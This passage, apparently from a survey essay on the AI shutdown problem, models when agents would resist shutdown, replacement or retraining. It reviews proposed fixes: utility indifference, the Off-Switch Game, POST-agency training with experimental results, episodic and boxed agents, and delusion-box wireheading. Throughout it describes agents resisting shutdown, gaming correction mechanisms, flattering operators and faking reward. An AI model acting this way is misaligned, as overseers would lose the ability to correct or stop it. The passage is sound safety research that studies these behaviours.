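Suppose the operators plan to replace the agent with a system that will do a fraction r of the agent's work. Shutdown then loses only the remaining 1 − r of that work, so the expected gain from resisting falls to 0.5 × (1 − r) × V. With γ at 0.99, the agent stops resisting once r exceeds about 0.80. A successor can be a good deal worse than the agent and still remove the incentive, because resisting itself sets the goal back a lot.

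The incentive reverses when r is above 1. If the successor would do 1.2 times the work, a handover adds 19.8 units toward the goal, and the agent would give up as much as that to bring one about. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's paperclip machine has this reversed incentive if it expects a faster machine to take over.

The incentive depends on the agent's own estimate of r, judged by its own goal. Suppose the agent expects its successor to be 10 per cent more productive, but sees only a 70 per cent chance that the successor will share its goal and counts the work as worthless otherwise. Then r is 0.77, and the agent resists a replacement that its operators consider an improvement. If Omohundro is right that each system is surer of its own commitment than of anyone else's, such cases would be common.

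There is a little evidence from language models. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, three leading models stopped resisting shutdown altogether when researchers at Google DeepMind told them that operators were going to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. An agent that cared only about getting the work done would also stop resisting. But the models also stopped resisting when the researchers told them how to shut themselves down, so clearer instructions may account for both results.

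### Long tasks and long horizons

So far the agent has had an endless supply of work. If it has only ten days of work left, continuing is worth about 9.5 units at γ = 0.99. The expected gain from resisting is half of that, well below the 10 units it would give up to resist. Resisting is worthwhile only if at least 23 days of work remain. Once the job is done, the agent gains nothing by continuing, unless it doubts that the job *is* done. If it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it missed something worth 100 units, staying on to check is worth 1 unit. It wouldn't give up 10 units for a one-in-two chance of checking, but it would take that chance if it lost nothing by doing so.

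In this example the incentive shrinks as the work runs out, because the work yields value each day. The incentive grows if the project instead yields 100 units on completion and nothing before. To an agent with γ at 0.95, that project is worth about 0.6 units when it has 100 days to go, so the agent accepts shutdown. With 31 days to go it is worth just over 20, and the agent starts to resist, although its goal and γ have not changed. Testing the off switch in the first month would therefore not show how the agent responds to shutdown in the last month.

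*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches the opposite result for an agent that faces the same choice every day. It defines the incentive as the difference in value between confronting humans at once and never doing so. For this agent, if confrontation isn't worthwhile at the start, it never becomes worthwhile. This result depends on the choice staying the same from day to day, which it doesn't in a project with a reward at the end.

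A deadline removes any reason to survive past it, but can strengthen the reason to resist interruption before it. Suppose the 100-unit project has ten days to go, γ is 0.99, and the operators want to pause the agent for a week. Without a deadline, the pause reduces the project's present value of 90 units by about 6, and the agent accepts it. If the project is worthless unless finished within ten days, the same pause eliminates all 90 units. The agent then has nearly as strong a reason to resist a pause as to resist deletion.

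How far ahead a system's goal extends is different from how long its task lasts. A window-cleaning robot with a ten-year contract may have a goal that covers only today's panes, so it has little reason to protect its place in year nine. A robot whose goal concerns how much forest there will be in a hundred years has a very long horizon, but it may finish its task in an afternoon. If the trees grow without help once it has sown the seeds, switching it off then does the forest no harm. If the seedlings need tending, the robot has a reason to stay on, and the strength of that reason depends on how many would die without it and whether anyone else would look after them.

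This distinction also affects how much we give up by building impatient agents. Thornley sees a worrying trade-off, because an agent patient enough to be useful will also make sacrifices to control its shutdown button. This is serious for projects whose value arrives at the end, since an impatient agent would neglect them. It is less serious for long jobs that somebody can divide into daily portions, each worth doing for its own sake, as with the windows.

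*The Veto Variable* replies to Gallow that some goals require the agent itself to keep operating, and that we don't need to draw desires at random to see that these goals favour survival. This reply is sound for those goals, but it doesn't cover the forest goal or any other goal that someone else could finish.

### Process, model and goal

Whether an agent loses anything from a shutdown also depends on whether the operators end the process, delete the stored model or retrain it. The agent can compare these by estimating how much of its present goal would still be achieved after each, as it would with a successor. The figures below are for the agent with γ = 0.99 and assume that an attempt succeeds half the time.

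| What the operators do | Expected gain from resisting, before the cost of 10 |
|---|---|
| End the process and restart it after a week | 3.4 |
| Delete the model and replace it with one that does 90 per cent of the work | 5.0 |
| Delete the model and put nothing in its place | 49.5 |
| Retrain the model for unrelated work | 49.5 |
| Retrain the model to undo one unit of its old work a day | 99.0 |

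This agent loses little when its process is stopped if someone will start it again. Losing the model matters only to the extent that nothing else would do the same work. Retraining for unrelated work is as bad as deletion, even though the system keeps running, and retraining that reverses the goal is twice as bad. Both retraining comparisons assume that the agent judges the retrained system by the goal it had before retraining. They fit Bostrom's view that keeping the goal is more fundamental than keeping any one implementation.

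An agent may therefore protect one of these and give up another. If it copies its model to a new server and then lets the operators end the original process, it has preserved the model and the goal but not the process. In Omohundro's example, a defeated military system instead accepts changes to its goals to avoid being destroyed.

Whether an agent with many copies has a reason to resist the loss of one depends on the work. If ten robots share a delivery round that any nine could manage, stopping one doesn't reduce the number of deliveries. If there are always more parcels than the robots can carry, stopping one loses as many deliveries as if it had been working alone. Copies also give no protection against a decision to withdraw the model everywhere.

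### Death as missing probability

None of these figures matter for an agent that cannot foresee its shutdown, such as an ordinary chess program or MuZero, the DeepMind game-playing system that Thornley gives as an example. But an agent can take its own end into account without an explicit concept of an off switch. The clearest case is in the theory of AIXI.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical model of an ideal learner. At each step it takes an action and receives a *percept* (an observation and a reward). It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, giving simpler ones more weight at the start. It then shifts weight towards the environments that predicted its percepts well and picks the action with the highest expected total of discounted reward. No computer could do these calculations exactly.

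Some programs AIXI considers eventually stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. As a result, AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. If it gives 60 per cent to a green light and 30 per cent to a red one, and nothing else is possible, 10 per cent is missing. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it is about to die, meaning that it will receive no more percepts and take no more actions.

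They prove that a reward-maximising agent treats the missing probability exactly like a chance of entering a state it can never leave, which gives a reward of 0 at every step. The two are equivalent because the steps after death add only zeros to the total. AIXI therefore behaves as if death had a reward of 0, though nobody assigned it one.

Adding the same constant to every reward normally doesn't change which action is best, since every course of action gains or loses the same amount. But an agent that dies early collects the constant fewer times, so the constant can change whether it prefers to survive. Martin and colleagues show that an agent that knows its environment will never take an action that leads to certain, immediate death if rewards can't be negative and some action promises a positive total. If all rewards are negative, it will always take such an action when it has one, because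 dying gives a total of 0, which is better than any negative total.

In the worked example, subtracting 2 from each day's value makes running worth −99 at γ = 0.99, while being off is still worth 0. The agent would accept a loss of up to 99 units to be shut down. If the subtraction also applied to every day spent off, being off would be worth −198, and the agent would again be 99 units better off running. An engineer could penalize only running time by accident. Suppose a maze robot loses a point for each step, to make it hurry, and gains 10 points at an exit 15 steps away. Reaching the exit leaves it with −5. Falling into a pit one step away ends the run at −1, so the robot heads for the pit.

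Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent destroys itself once it is competent enough. They caution that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous, and that agents people can build may behave differently from AIXI.

AIXI becomes more confident over time that it will survive, whatever the real danger, because it cannot learn from its own death. Suppose it gives equal weight to two worlds that are identical except that one has a 10 per cent chance of killing it at each step. Every percept it receives slightly favours the safe world, because in the dangerous one it might have died before receiving it. After 20 steps, the dangerous world's share has fallen from 50 to about 11 per cent, and AIXI's estimate of the chance of dying at the next step has fallen from 5 to about 1 per cent, even if the true figure is 10 per cent.

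This weakens the reason for guarding against shutdown in advance. In the worked example, the agent was certain that the operators would act. If it thought there was only a 5 per cent chance that they would, its expected gain from resisting would drop from 49.5 to about 2.5, too little to outweigh the downside of resisting. AIXI doesn't become reckless in every respect, though. If it has always kept away from a cliff, its survival is no evidence of what would happen if it jumped, so it can still believe that the fall would kill it.

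Hutter has since questioned whether missing probability represents death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write that they know of no strong arguments that the two tend to coincide. A program that stops producing output may just make no further predictions, and then the missing probability measures ignorance. Wyeth and Hutter examine an agent that responds pessimistically, by assuming the worst rewards that could follow.

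The two readings can lead to different choices. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step, while a risky action gives 2 but has a one-in-two chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. With γ at 0.5, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 in total. If the end of the interaction means death, always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. If it means ignorance, the pessimistic agent assumes it will receive 1, the lowest reward in this environment, at every later step. Always choosing the risky action is then worth 4/3, so the agent takes the risk.

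Under the pessimistic rule, adding the same amount to every reward no longer matters either, because the assumed worst case shifts by that amount too. Wyeth and Hutter accept that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. So how AIXI treats its own end depends on an interpretation that its equations don't specify.

### When survival becomes an end

In all these cases the agent values survival only for what it leads to. Training can also produce an agent that values a means for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) traces this to how engineers learn reward functions from people's choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them but want to be healthy. A common method treats the choice as evidence of what the person finds rewarding in itself, so the learned reward partly measures what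 people expect to be useful later.

Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states to show how much damage this can do. An agent starts in a common state, from which its attempts to move on rarely succeed. It then passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1 and a final state with a large reward before returning to the common state. If an attempt to move on succeeds 1 per cent of the time and the final reward is 100, going round the loop earns about 0.97 per step on average. Suppose the learned reward gives the intermediate state +5 because people recognise it as progress. By that measure, staying there earns 5 per step, against about 1 for going round, so the agent stays for ever and actually earns −1 per step, the worst average possible. They prove that even a slight mixing of means and ends leads to this result if the final reward is large enough and moving on is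 hard enough.

Something similar has happened in practice. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a learned reward function climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung.

Marklund and colleagues give a hypothetical example about shutdown. Suppose people want the agent to shut down, and the learned reward function also rewards steps towards shutting down. The agent may then stay on to keep taking those steps and collecting the reward. Its survival would be a means to a goal that nobody intended, so their description of the agent as treating self-preservation as an end in itself doesn't quite fit.

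A plainer case is a delivery robot whose trainers reward it for keeping itself running, because it can't deliver parcels otherwise. Suppose it comes to value each day of its own operation at 0.5 units, on top of the day's deliveries. With γ at 0.99, its expected gain from resisting a successor that does 1.2 times the work is 0.5 × (1 − 1.2 + 0.5) × 99, or about 15 units. That is more than the 10 units it loses by resisting, so it resists. A robot that cared only about deliveries would help with the handover. When there are no more parcels to deliver, the first robot's expected gain from resisting is still about 25 units, while the second's is zero.

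## Can an agent pursue distant goals without resisting shutdown?

If an agent resists shutdown because it would lose 99 units by stopping, its designers could credit it with 99 units for stopping. Stuart Armstrong proposed this idea, called *utility indifference*, in 2010, and Nate Soares and colleagues examined it in 2015. It removes only the agent's prediction that continuing is worth more than stopping, leaving its goal and patience unchanged.

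### Paying the agent to stop

The designers write two utility functions, a normal one that applies if nobody presses the shutdown button and one favouring shutdown that applies if somebody does. After a press, the agent also receives a correction equal to the utility it would have expected without the press minus the utility it expects from shutting down. Suppose continuing is worth 99 units, an orderly shutdown is worth 5, and resisting would lose the agent 10. The correction is then 94, and the agent expects 99 whether or not somebody presses the button. Resisting would only leave it worse off, so it doesn't resist.

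Soares and colleagues wanted more than this. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists their five demands: the agent should shut down when someone presses the button, not prevent the press, not cause it, make sure any new agents it creates are equally correctable, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

The correction gives the agent a reason to break the second and third demands through what Soares and colleagues called managing the news. Suppose the agent will soon learn whether a contract has come through, with even odds. It expects to produce 10 units with the contract and 2 without it, or 6 on average. It arranges for the button to be pressed only if the contract falls through. The button now stays up only if the contract comes through, so the expected value of not being shut down is 10, and the correction raises the value of shutdown to 10 as well. The agent has raised its expected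 value from 6 to 10 without doing any more work.

Designers also have to decide which expectation to match. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a naive version in which the agent's reward for stopping equals what it would expect from carrying on once it faces the button. Suppose it expects 99 units if it never faces the button, but only 60 once it does, because its operators will have taken away some of its tools. A reward of 60 makes it willing to stop when it reaches the button, but it would still give up as much as 39 units beforehand to avoid the button or to turn itself into an agent without one. Matching what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether removes this particular incentive.

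The demand about new agents is harder to meet. If the agent has built helpers that keep running after it stops, shutdown might be worth −20 instead of 5. The correction then rises from 94 to 119, so the total stays at 99. The agent therefore gains nothing by fitting the helpers with an off switch, and wouldn't do it if that meant losing even one unit of utility. According to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Soares and colleagues proved that the designs they considered failed this demand, and concluded that the problem was wide open. An indifferent agent also has no reason to repair a broken shutdown button.

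*Human Control* (2023) proves that utility indifference works under certain conditions. Pursuing the normal goal must leave a human alert enough to order a shutdown and able to shut down everything, including any helpers. The agent must also consider every instruction possible, and taking precautions against a harmful shutdown must not set back its work. The proof assumes much of what the designers wanted the agent to ensure.

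*Corrigibility Transformation* offers a different construction, which can start from any goal. The agent plans as if it could turn down a shutdown request without losing anything, and then accepts the request when it comes. Since it expects requests to be harmless, it has no reason to prevent them. The paper claims that this construction meets every demand except the one about new agents, and adds an extension to address that one.

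### Making the agent unsure of its goal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues focus on what the agent knows. In their Off-Switch Game, a robot aims to maximise a human's utility but doesn't know how much utility, u, the human would gain or lose from a proposed action. The robot can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

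Suppose the robot thinks u is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- If it waits, a human who knows u will allow the action when u is +10 and stop it when u is −10. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot therefore leaves the switch alone in order to achieve more of its goal. The human switches it off only when going ahead would be worse, so the robot no longer predicts that being shut down means achieving less. The goal can be as far in the future as the designers like, provided the human can judge the action now.

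The robot gains 4 units by waiting only because the human catches its mistakes. Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether u is positive or negative. Waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is less than 2 if e is above 0.4. If the robot becomes 99 per cent sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10e, so it stops deferring once the human errs more than 1 per cent of the time. With these stakes, the robot defers only while it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot itself is. A robot that is completely certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting even for a perfect human, and any delay would make acting at once the better choice. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends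 on only five statistics.

Certainty does no harm if the robot is right about the action. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that even a robot that knew the human's utility function exactly could still be wrong, and so need an off switch, because the human and the robot may have different information about the world. The danger is a robot that is certain but mistaken, because it can't tell that it is mistaken.

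The philosopher Sven Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that even a small chance of human error can make an agent do better by acting without asking. A personal assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks her utility from the booking is equally likely to be any value from −10 to 90, so it is 90 per cent sure that she would like it. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 40, and asking first has an expected utility of 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants. But Alice might mumble, lie or deceive herself, and if there is more than about a 1.2 per cent chance that her answer misleads Rob, it does better by booking without asking.

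Rob is still willing to hear what Alice thinks. With a 2 per cent chance of a misleading answer, it would listen and then book the hotel whatever she said. Neth uses this case to distinguish listening from deferring, which the Off-Switch Game treats as the same thing. An agent that values information has a reason to listen to the human, but not necessarily to let the human's answer decide what it does.

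He also doubts that every agent will value information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never leaves an agent worse off in expectation if the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the standard rule of probability. Designers might prefer an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, which can rationally refuse evidence because it might be misled. The standard rule is also too demanding for any computer to follow in every case. An agent that knows it may update wrongly should sometimes turn information down, although Good's theorem doesn't show how often.

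Neth accepts that a robot should overrule a human who is probably mistaken, if the robot's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the game was appealing because the robot would defer to humans while it learned their preferences, so designers wouldn't have to specify those preferences correctly. If deference depends on the robot's initial beliefs about those preferences, the designers have to get those beliefs right instead, and Neth sees no reason to think that is easier. *Corrigibility Transformation* adds that the result applies only to an agent already trying to maximise a human's utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee. For an agent that cares about paperclips, Alice's wishes are worth knowing only if they affect the number of paperclips.

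### No preference about running time

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length, where a history's length is the time until shutdown. Such a delivery robot prefers six parcels to five in a one-day history, and ten to nine in a two-day history. But it has no preference between a one-day history and a two-day one, however many parcels each contains. This approach doesn't require the agent to care about people.

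This is different from being indifferent between them. If five parcels in one day were exactly as good as nine in two days, adding a tenth parcel would make the longer history better. Thornley's agent would still have no preference, even with a thousandth parcel. No single utility scale can represent such preferences, so the design drops the assumption that an agent can rank all its options. In behavioural terms, an agent prefers one option to another if it reliably picks it, and lacks a preference if it picks at random. Given a free choice, Thornley's agent picks a length at random and then does as well as it can in that time.

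Real agents seldom choose the length of a history directly. They choose actions that make an early shutdown more or less likely. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, an agent with these preferences will not change those odds if doing so means a worse result at every possible length. A test from *Towards Shutdownable Agents* illustrates the kind of trade this rules out. A language model summarising a legal case could write a script to manage its running time, which would delay its probable shutdown but leave less time for the summary.

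| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 65% | 3 | 9 | 5.1 |
| Write the script | 25% | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score writes the script, but Thornley's agent doesn't, because the script lowers the score whether shutdown comes early or late.

This still leaves room for distant goals. Thornley derives a stronger condition under which the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely shutdown is at each time. Suppose a robot can deliver two parcels today and none tomorrow, or recharge today and deliver five tomorrow. Delivering today gives two parcels whether shutdown comes tonight or tomorrow night, while recharging gives none if it comes tonight and five if it comes tomorrow night. In the simplest version of the rule, the robot adds the parcels from both cases. It recharges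 because that totals five, while delivering today totals four. The robot invests in the future, but acts as if it couldn't change its chance of being shut down.

An agent with no reason to resist shutdown might also be reckless. Suppose such a robot could deliver twelve parcels a day instead of ten by driving on the pavement, but its operators would very probably switch it off for doing so. It would drive on the pavement, because that yields more parcels for any given length of service. An ordinary agent with the same goal might keep to the road to stay in service. Removing the reason to resist shutdown therefore also removes a reason to avoid behaviour that would lead to it, though the operators can at least switch this robot off and retrain it.

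### Training the preference in

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) test a way of training agents to choose like this. Their agents collect coins on grids of up to five squares by five. Each run ends after a set number of moves, and stepping on a button delays the end. In one grid, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before the run ends, or press the button and reach a coin worth 4. The ideal agent presses the button half the time, collecting the 4 when it does and the 2 when it doesn't.

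An agent that simply earned the value of its coins would learn to press the button every time. Cullen and colleagues instead have the agent repeat the same grid in a series of 32 runs, and reward it on run number i for a coin of value c by the formula

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose, so the best short run and the best long run both start with a score of 1. The number of available lengths is k, and a counts how often the agent has already chosen this one. The constant λ is 0.9. Suppose the agent has chosen the long run twice and is now choosing its third run. Another perfect long run would earn 0.9, while a perfect short run would earn about 1.11. Alternating would earn the most, but the agent can't remember or observe its earlier choices, so its best option is to choose at random with even odds. Thornley and colleagues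 proved in an earlier paper that every optimal policy under this reward randomises evenly between lengths and does as well as possible within each.

Cullen and colleagues trained agents on 976 grids with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 grids with new designs. *Neutrality* measures how randomly the agent chooses a length, from 0 if it always chooses the same one to 1 if it chooses each with equal probability. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

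| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.77 | 0.74 |

An agent that chose one of the two lengths about 79 per cent of the time would score 0.75 for neutrality, so these agents clearly choose at random, but some way from even odds. Their higher usefulness surprised the researchers. The agents with the ordinary reward did better on the grids they had trained on. The researchers' explanation is that random choice kept the other agents from fitting those grids too closely.

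The team also fine-tuned four language models on written tasks in which the model chose when it would shut down and how good its work would be. In October 2026, the team replaced its first language-model results after finding that the order of the options had partly influenced them. For the corrected results in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, it used bigger models, shuffled the options and had the models reason before answering. It then tested the models on choices like the legal summary, which were not in their training. The figures below show the share of answers in which the model gave up quality to delay shutdown. In the low-gain test, doing so raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

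| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, new reward | Low-gain test, ordinary reward | Low-gain test, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The new reward moved every model in the predicted direction. Noise alone can't explain this, because it would pull the shares towards 50 per cent, and two fell below that. On average, the models still changed their shutdown odds at least 95 per cent of the time when doing so improved the work. But in the main test, all four still accepted a loss to delay shutdown in about two-thirds of their answers or more, which an agent of the kind Thornley describes would never do. The models were also choosing options in a written scenario, and their choices didn't affect how long they ran.

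### What neutral agents give up

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad objects that this kind of neutrality wastes opportunities. He compares the neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay tax because, whether or not they go to jail for it, they would be richer if they hadn't paid. This person ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely. Likewise, the neutral agent does its best for each length of run but ignores the fact that it could often get more done by making the run longer.

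In the grid with the two coins, an agent that always presses the button collects 4 per run, while the ideal neutral agent averages 3. If the further coin were worth 100, they would average 100 and 51 respectively. Both agents would still score a perfect 1 for usefulness, because that measure compares each run only with others of the same length. Thorstad regards the neutral agent's lower average as a safety tax, and thinks we should find out how likely agents are to resist shutdown before accepting it.

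Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure isn't usefulness in the ordinary sense. They chose it because an agent trained to collect the most coins overall would learn to prefer longer runs, a preference they want to avoid. Thornley argues that neutral agents can also be useful in the ordinary sense, but the team hasn't tested this yet.

How much the tax matters depends on who controls the running time. If the operators know a job needs three more days, they can grant them, and a neutral agent will use the time as well as any other agent. The tax arises when the agent has to secure the time itself, for instance by renewing a server contract that nobody else is watching. Operators could handle many such cases in advance, but a long project in a changing environment is likely to produce some that nobody foresaw.

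According to a reply in the discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, having these preferences doesn't guarantee that a neutral agent won't build other agents that resist shutdown. However, according to the same reply, an exact copy of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and a neutral agent wouldn't use any resources to avoid shutdown by hiding what it was building.

### Caring only about the present episode

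A more direct approach is to give up the distant goal. An *episodic* agent operates in periods with fixed ends and optimizes only for reward in the current period. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* lists Dalrymple's related 2022 proposal to put a time limit on an agent's utility function so that the agent prefers to shut down after a certain period.

An episodic agent has less reason to resist shutdown as the episode runs out, and no reason to object if its operators delete or retrain the stored model between episodes. During an episode, it can still be like Russell's coffee robot, which can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. It would then disable its off switch if it could do so at no loss.

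Michael Cohen and colleagues proposed a design that combines short episodes with physical confinement. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room and communicates only with a human operator inside, who gives it its rewards. Opening the door ends the episode. The agent might persuade the operator to do something for it outside, such as copying it to another machine, but the operator would have to leave first, and the agent could then earn no more reward in that episode. It therefore has no reason to seek influence outside the room. It does have a reason to influence the operator while the door is shut, for example by flattering them into giving a higher reward.

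The operator could use such an agent for work they can judge before leaving the room, such as checking a proof or finding the fault in a design. They could also ask it for a plan to grow a forest over the next hundred years, but its reward would depend on how good the plan looks to the operator today, because the trees will grow or die long after the episode ends. If the operator can't tell a plan with a hidden flaw from a sound one, the agent gets the same reward for either. The agent also can't change the plan later if there is a drought.

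Operators could work around this by running many episodes in a row and rewarding the agent for progress at the end of each. A human would then pursue the distant goal and decide what counts as progress, while the agent worked only towards the next stage. This suits the window-cleaning robot, whose work anyone can inspect at the end of the day. It suits a project much less well if its early stages give little indication of whether it will succeed.

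The design also works only if the agent doesn't care what happens after the episode ends, and episodic training doesn't guarantee that. The CoinRun agent learned to head for the end of the level instead of the coin. Similarly, an agent trained in ten-day episodes could learn to value finished work whenever it arrives, if nothing in its training distinguished that goal from finishing work within ten days.

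## Must the goal be about the real world?

A delivery robot's designers usually want its goal to be about real parcels. The goal could instead be about the signal that reports a delivery, or about parcels that exist only in a simulator. These goals can produce the same behaviour for a long time, since the signal normally arrives when the parcel does. But they differ in what counts as success and what counts as the agent ceasing to exist, so they give the agent reason to protect different things.

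| What the goal is about | Success | The agent's end | What it has reason to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own inputs | The robot receives a "parcel delivered" signal | It stops receiving the signal for good | The signal, and whatever receives it |
| Events in a simulated world | A simulated parcel reaches a simulated door | The simulation stops for good, or the simulated robot does | The simulated robot, and the real computer if the agent can affect it |
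| Events in the real world | A real parcel reaches a real door | It can no longer affect deliveries | Its ability to act, and accurate information about parcels |

Suppose someone cuts the wire that carries the delivery signal. A robot that cares about the signal loses everything it values, while one that cares about real parcels loses a useful source of information but may still deliver as many parcels as before.

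### Goals about inputs

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what a very capable learner would do if it could rewrite its own inputs. They imagined a *delusion box* that sits between the world and the agent. At each step the world produces an observation, the box applies a function d: O → O to it, where O is the set of possible observations, and the agent receives the result. The agent chooses d as part of its action. At first d leaves every observation unchanged, but the agent could pick a d that turns all of them into "parcel delivered". The box stands for any shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that gives out reward.

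Ring and Orseau considered four agents. All four plan in the same way as AIXI, the ideal learner described earlier, and differ only in what they value and when:

- The *reward agent* values a number between 0 and 1 that arrives with each observation, and looks a fixed number of steps ahead.
- The *goal agent* gets one unit, once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal. Each step of delay halves the unit's value.
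- The *prediction agent* gets one unit each time it correctly predicts its next input.
- The *knowledge agent* values ruling out as many possible environments as it can by some distant step.

The reward agent can set the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. It may be unsure whether the box exists. Let P(DB) be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone.

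1. If it tries to use the box, it expects more than P(DB) × 1 per step, even if it counts on nothing when there is no box.
2. If it doesn't try, it expects less than P(DB) × r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) × 1. This generously assumes a perfect reward in a world without a box.
3. Using the box is therefore better once P(DB) is above 1/(2 − r̄).

A reward agent that averages 0.5 from honest work will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists. If it averages 0.9, it may wait until it is about 91 per cent sure, because it has less to gain. These are the latest points at which it would switch, because the second step overstates the value of honest work. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be as sure of the box as the argument requires.

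The goal agent will use the box at a much lower P(DB) if faking is quick. If it can fake the right observations in three steps but needs ten to reach the goal properly, it will use the box once P(DB) exceeds 2^(3 − 10), or 1 in 128. The prediction agent uses the box to show itself something easy to predict. Only the knowledge agent has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing about the outside world from observations it chose itself.

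### Why a deluded agent would protect itself

So far nothing could harm these agents. Ring and Orseau then put the agent's program inside the environment, which can read and rewrite it. They also introduce a *survival agent*, which gets one unit at every step when its program is still the original one and nothing otherwise. They argue that the best possible reward agent behaves exactly like the survival agent, under special conditions:

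- The only program that can replace the agent's own is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show 0.
- The agent can fake its reward while still receiving everything else the world sends, including information about its true reward.
- The agent already knows how its environment works.

The reward agent keeps the box at 1 while its program is intact, but the box shows 0 if the simpleton takes over. The agent therefore gets its full reward exactly when its program is unchanged, and an unchanged program is what the survival agent values. The two also look equally far ahead, so they make the same choices.

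Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements" backed by "arguments", and don't claim to have proved them fully. They think it reasonable to expect that an agent still learning about its environment would come to behave the same way, but they don't show that it would.

The reward agent's reason to protect itself depends largely on the condition about the simpleton. The agent counts every reward that arrives, including those after another program has taken over. If the replacement also kept the box at 1, the reward agent would lose nothing, while the survival agent would lose everything it values. So the reward agent still protects itself only as a means, much as the paperclip machine does when it expects no successor.

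In Ring and Orseau's model, the agent preserves its program, which includes its goal. Nobody can stop the running process, because an idealised computer outside the environment runs whatever program the environment contains. On ordinary hardware, cutting the power would stop both the process and the rewards. An agent that treats its own end as a string of zero rewards, as Martin and colleagues think AIXI does, would have a reason to prevent a power cut as well as protect its program.

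Self-preservation therefore doesn't require a goal about the real world. The reward agent's goal no longer depends on whether anyone's parcel arrives, but the agent has a reason to keep engineers away from its program. It still has to distinguish real events from staged ones, because only a real engineer can change its code.

The goal agent and the prediction agent are in a harder position because they have to replace their observations with fake ones, so they can't watch for threats. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal agent might first look for somewhere safe to use the box, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. It might also decide to pursue its goal without the box. The knowledge agent has to keep its program intact to continue choosing informative actions, but surviving isn't enough, since an agent can stay safe and learn nothing.

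Even the survival agent can protect itself badly. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent assigns a high enough probability to being in such an environment, it never tries the action again, so it would never find out if the action had become harmless.

A goal about inputs can also make an agent harder to replace. In the earlier worked example, a successor that did 90 per cent of the agent's work reduced the expected gain from resisting shutdown from 49.5 units to 5.0. If the agent values only signals that it receives itself, its successor's deliveries have no value to it, and the gain stays at 49.5. But operators could easily satisfy such an agent after taking it out of service by leaving it running with its signal at the maximum, as long as it trusted them to continue.

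### Keeping the goal about the world

Omohundro expected capable agents to avoid deluding themselves. In 2008 he used the term *counterfeit utility* for a high reading on an agent's measure of success when the agent hasn't succeeded. He argued that self-improving systems would protect both their utility functions and their utility measurements from corruption.

Omohundro's chess robot has an internal register that counts the games it has won. In his conference talk, he points out that if its utility function is "make this register as big as possible", it can simply increase the number without playing. If its utility depends on winning actual games, increasing the number achieves nothing. He concludes that designers can avoid the problem by defining the utility function in terms of what they want to happen in the world.

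But the robot can only infer how many games it has won from its camera and its register. If a fault adds a thousand wins to the register and the robot can't tell them from real ones, it may choose its next moves based on false information. A robot whose goal is to win real games therefore has a reason to check the register against other evidence and to protect its camera. By contrast, the designers of Ring and Orseau's goal agent may have wanted it to change the world, but they defined success in terms of observations, which the agent could produce more quickly by faking them.

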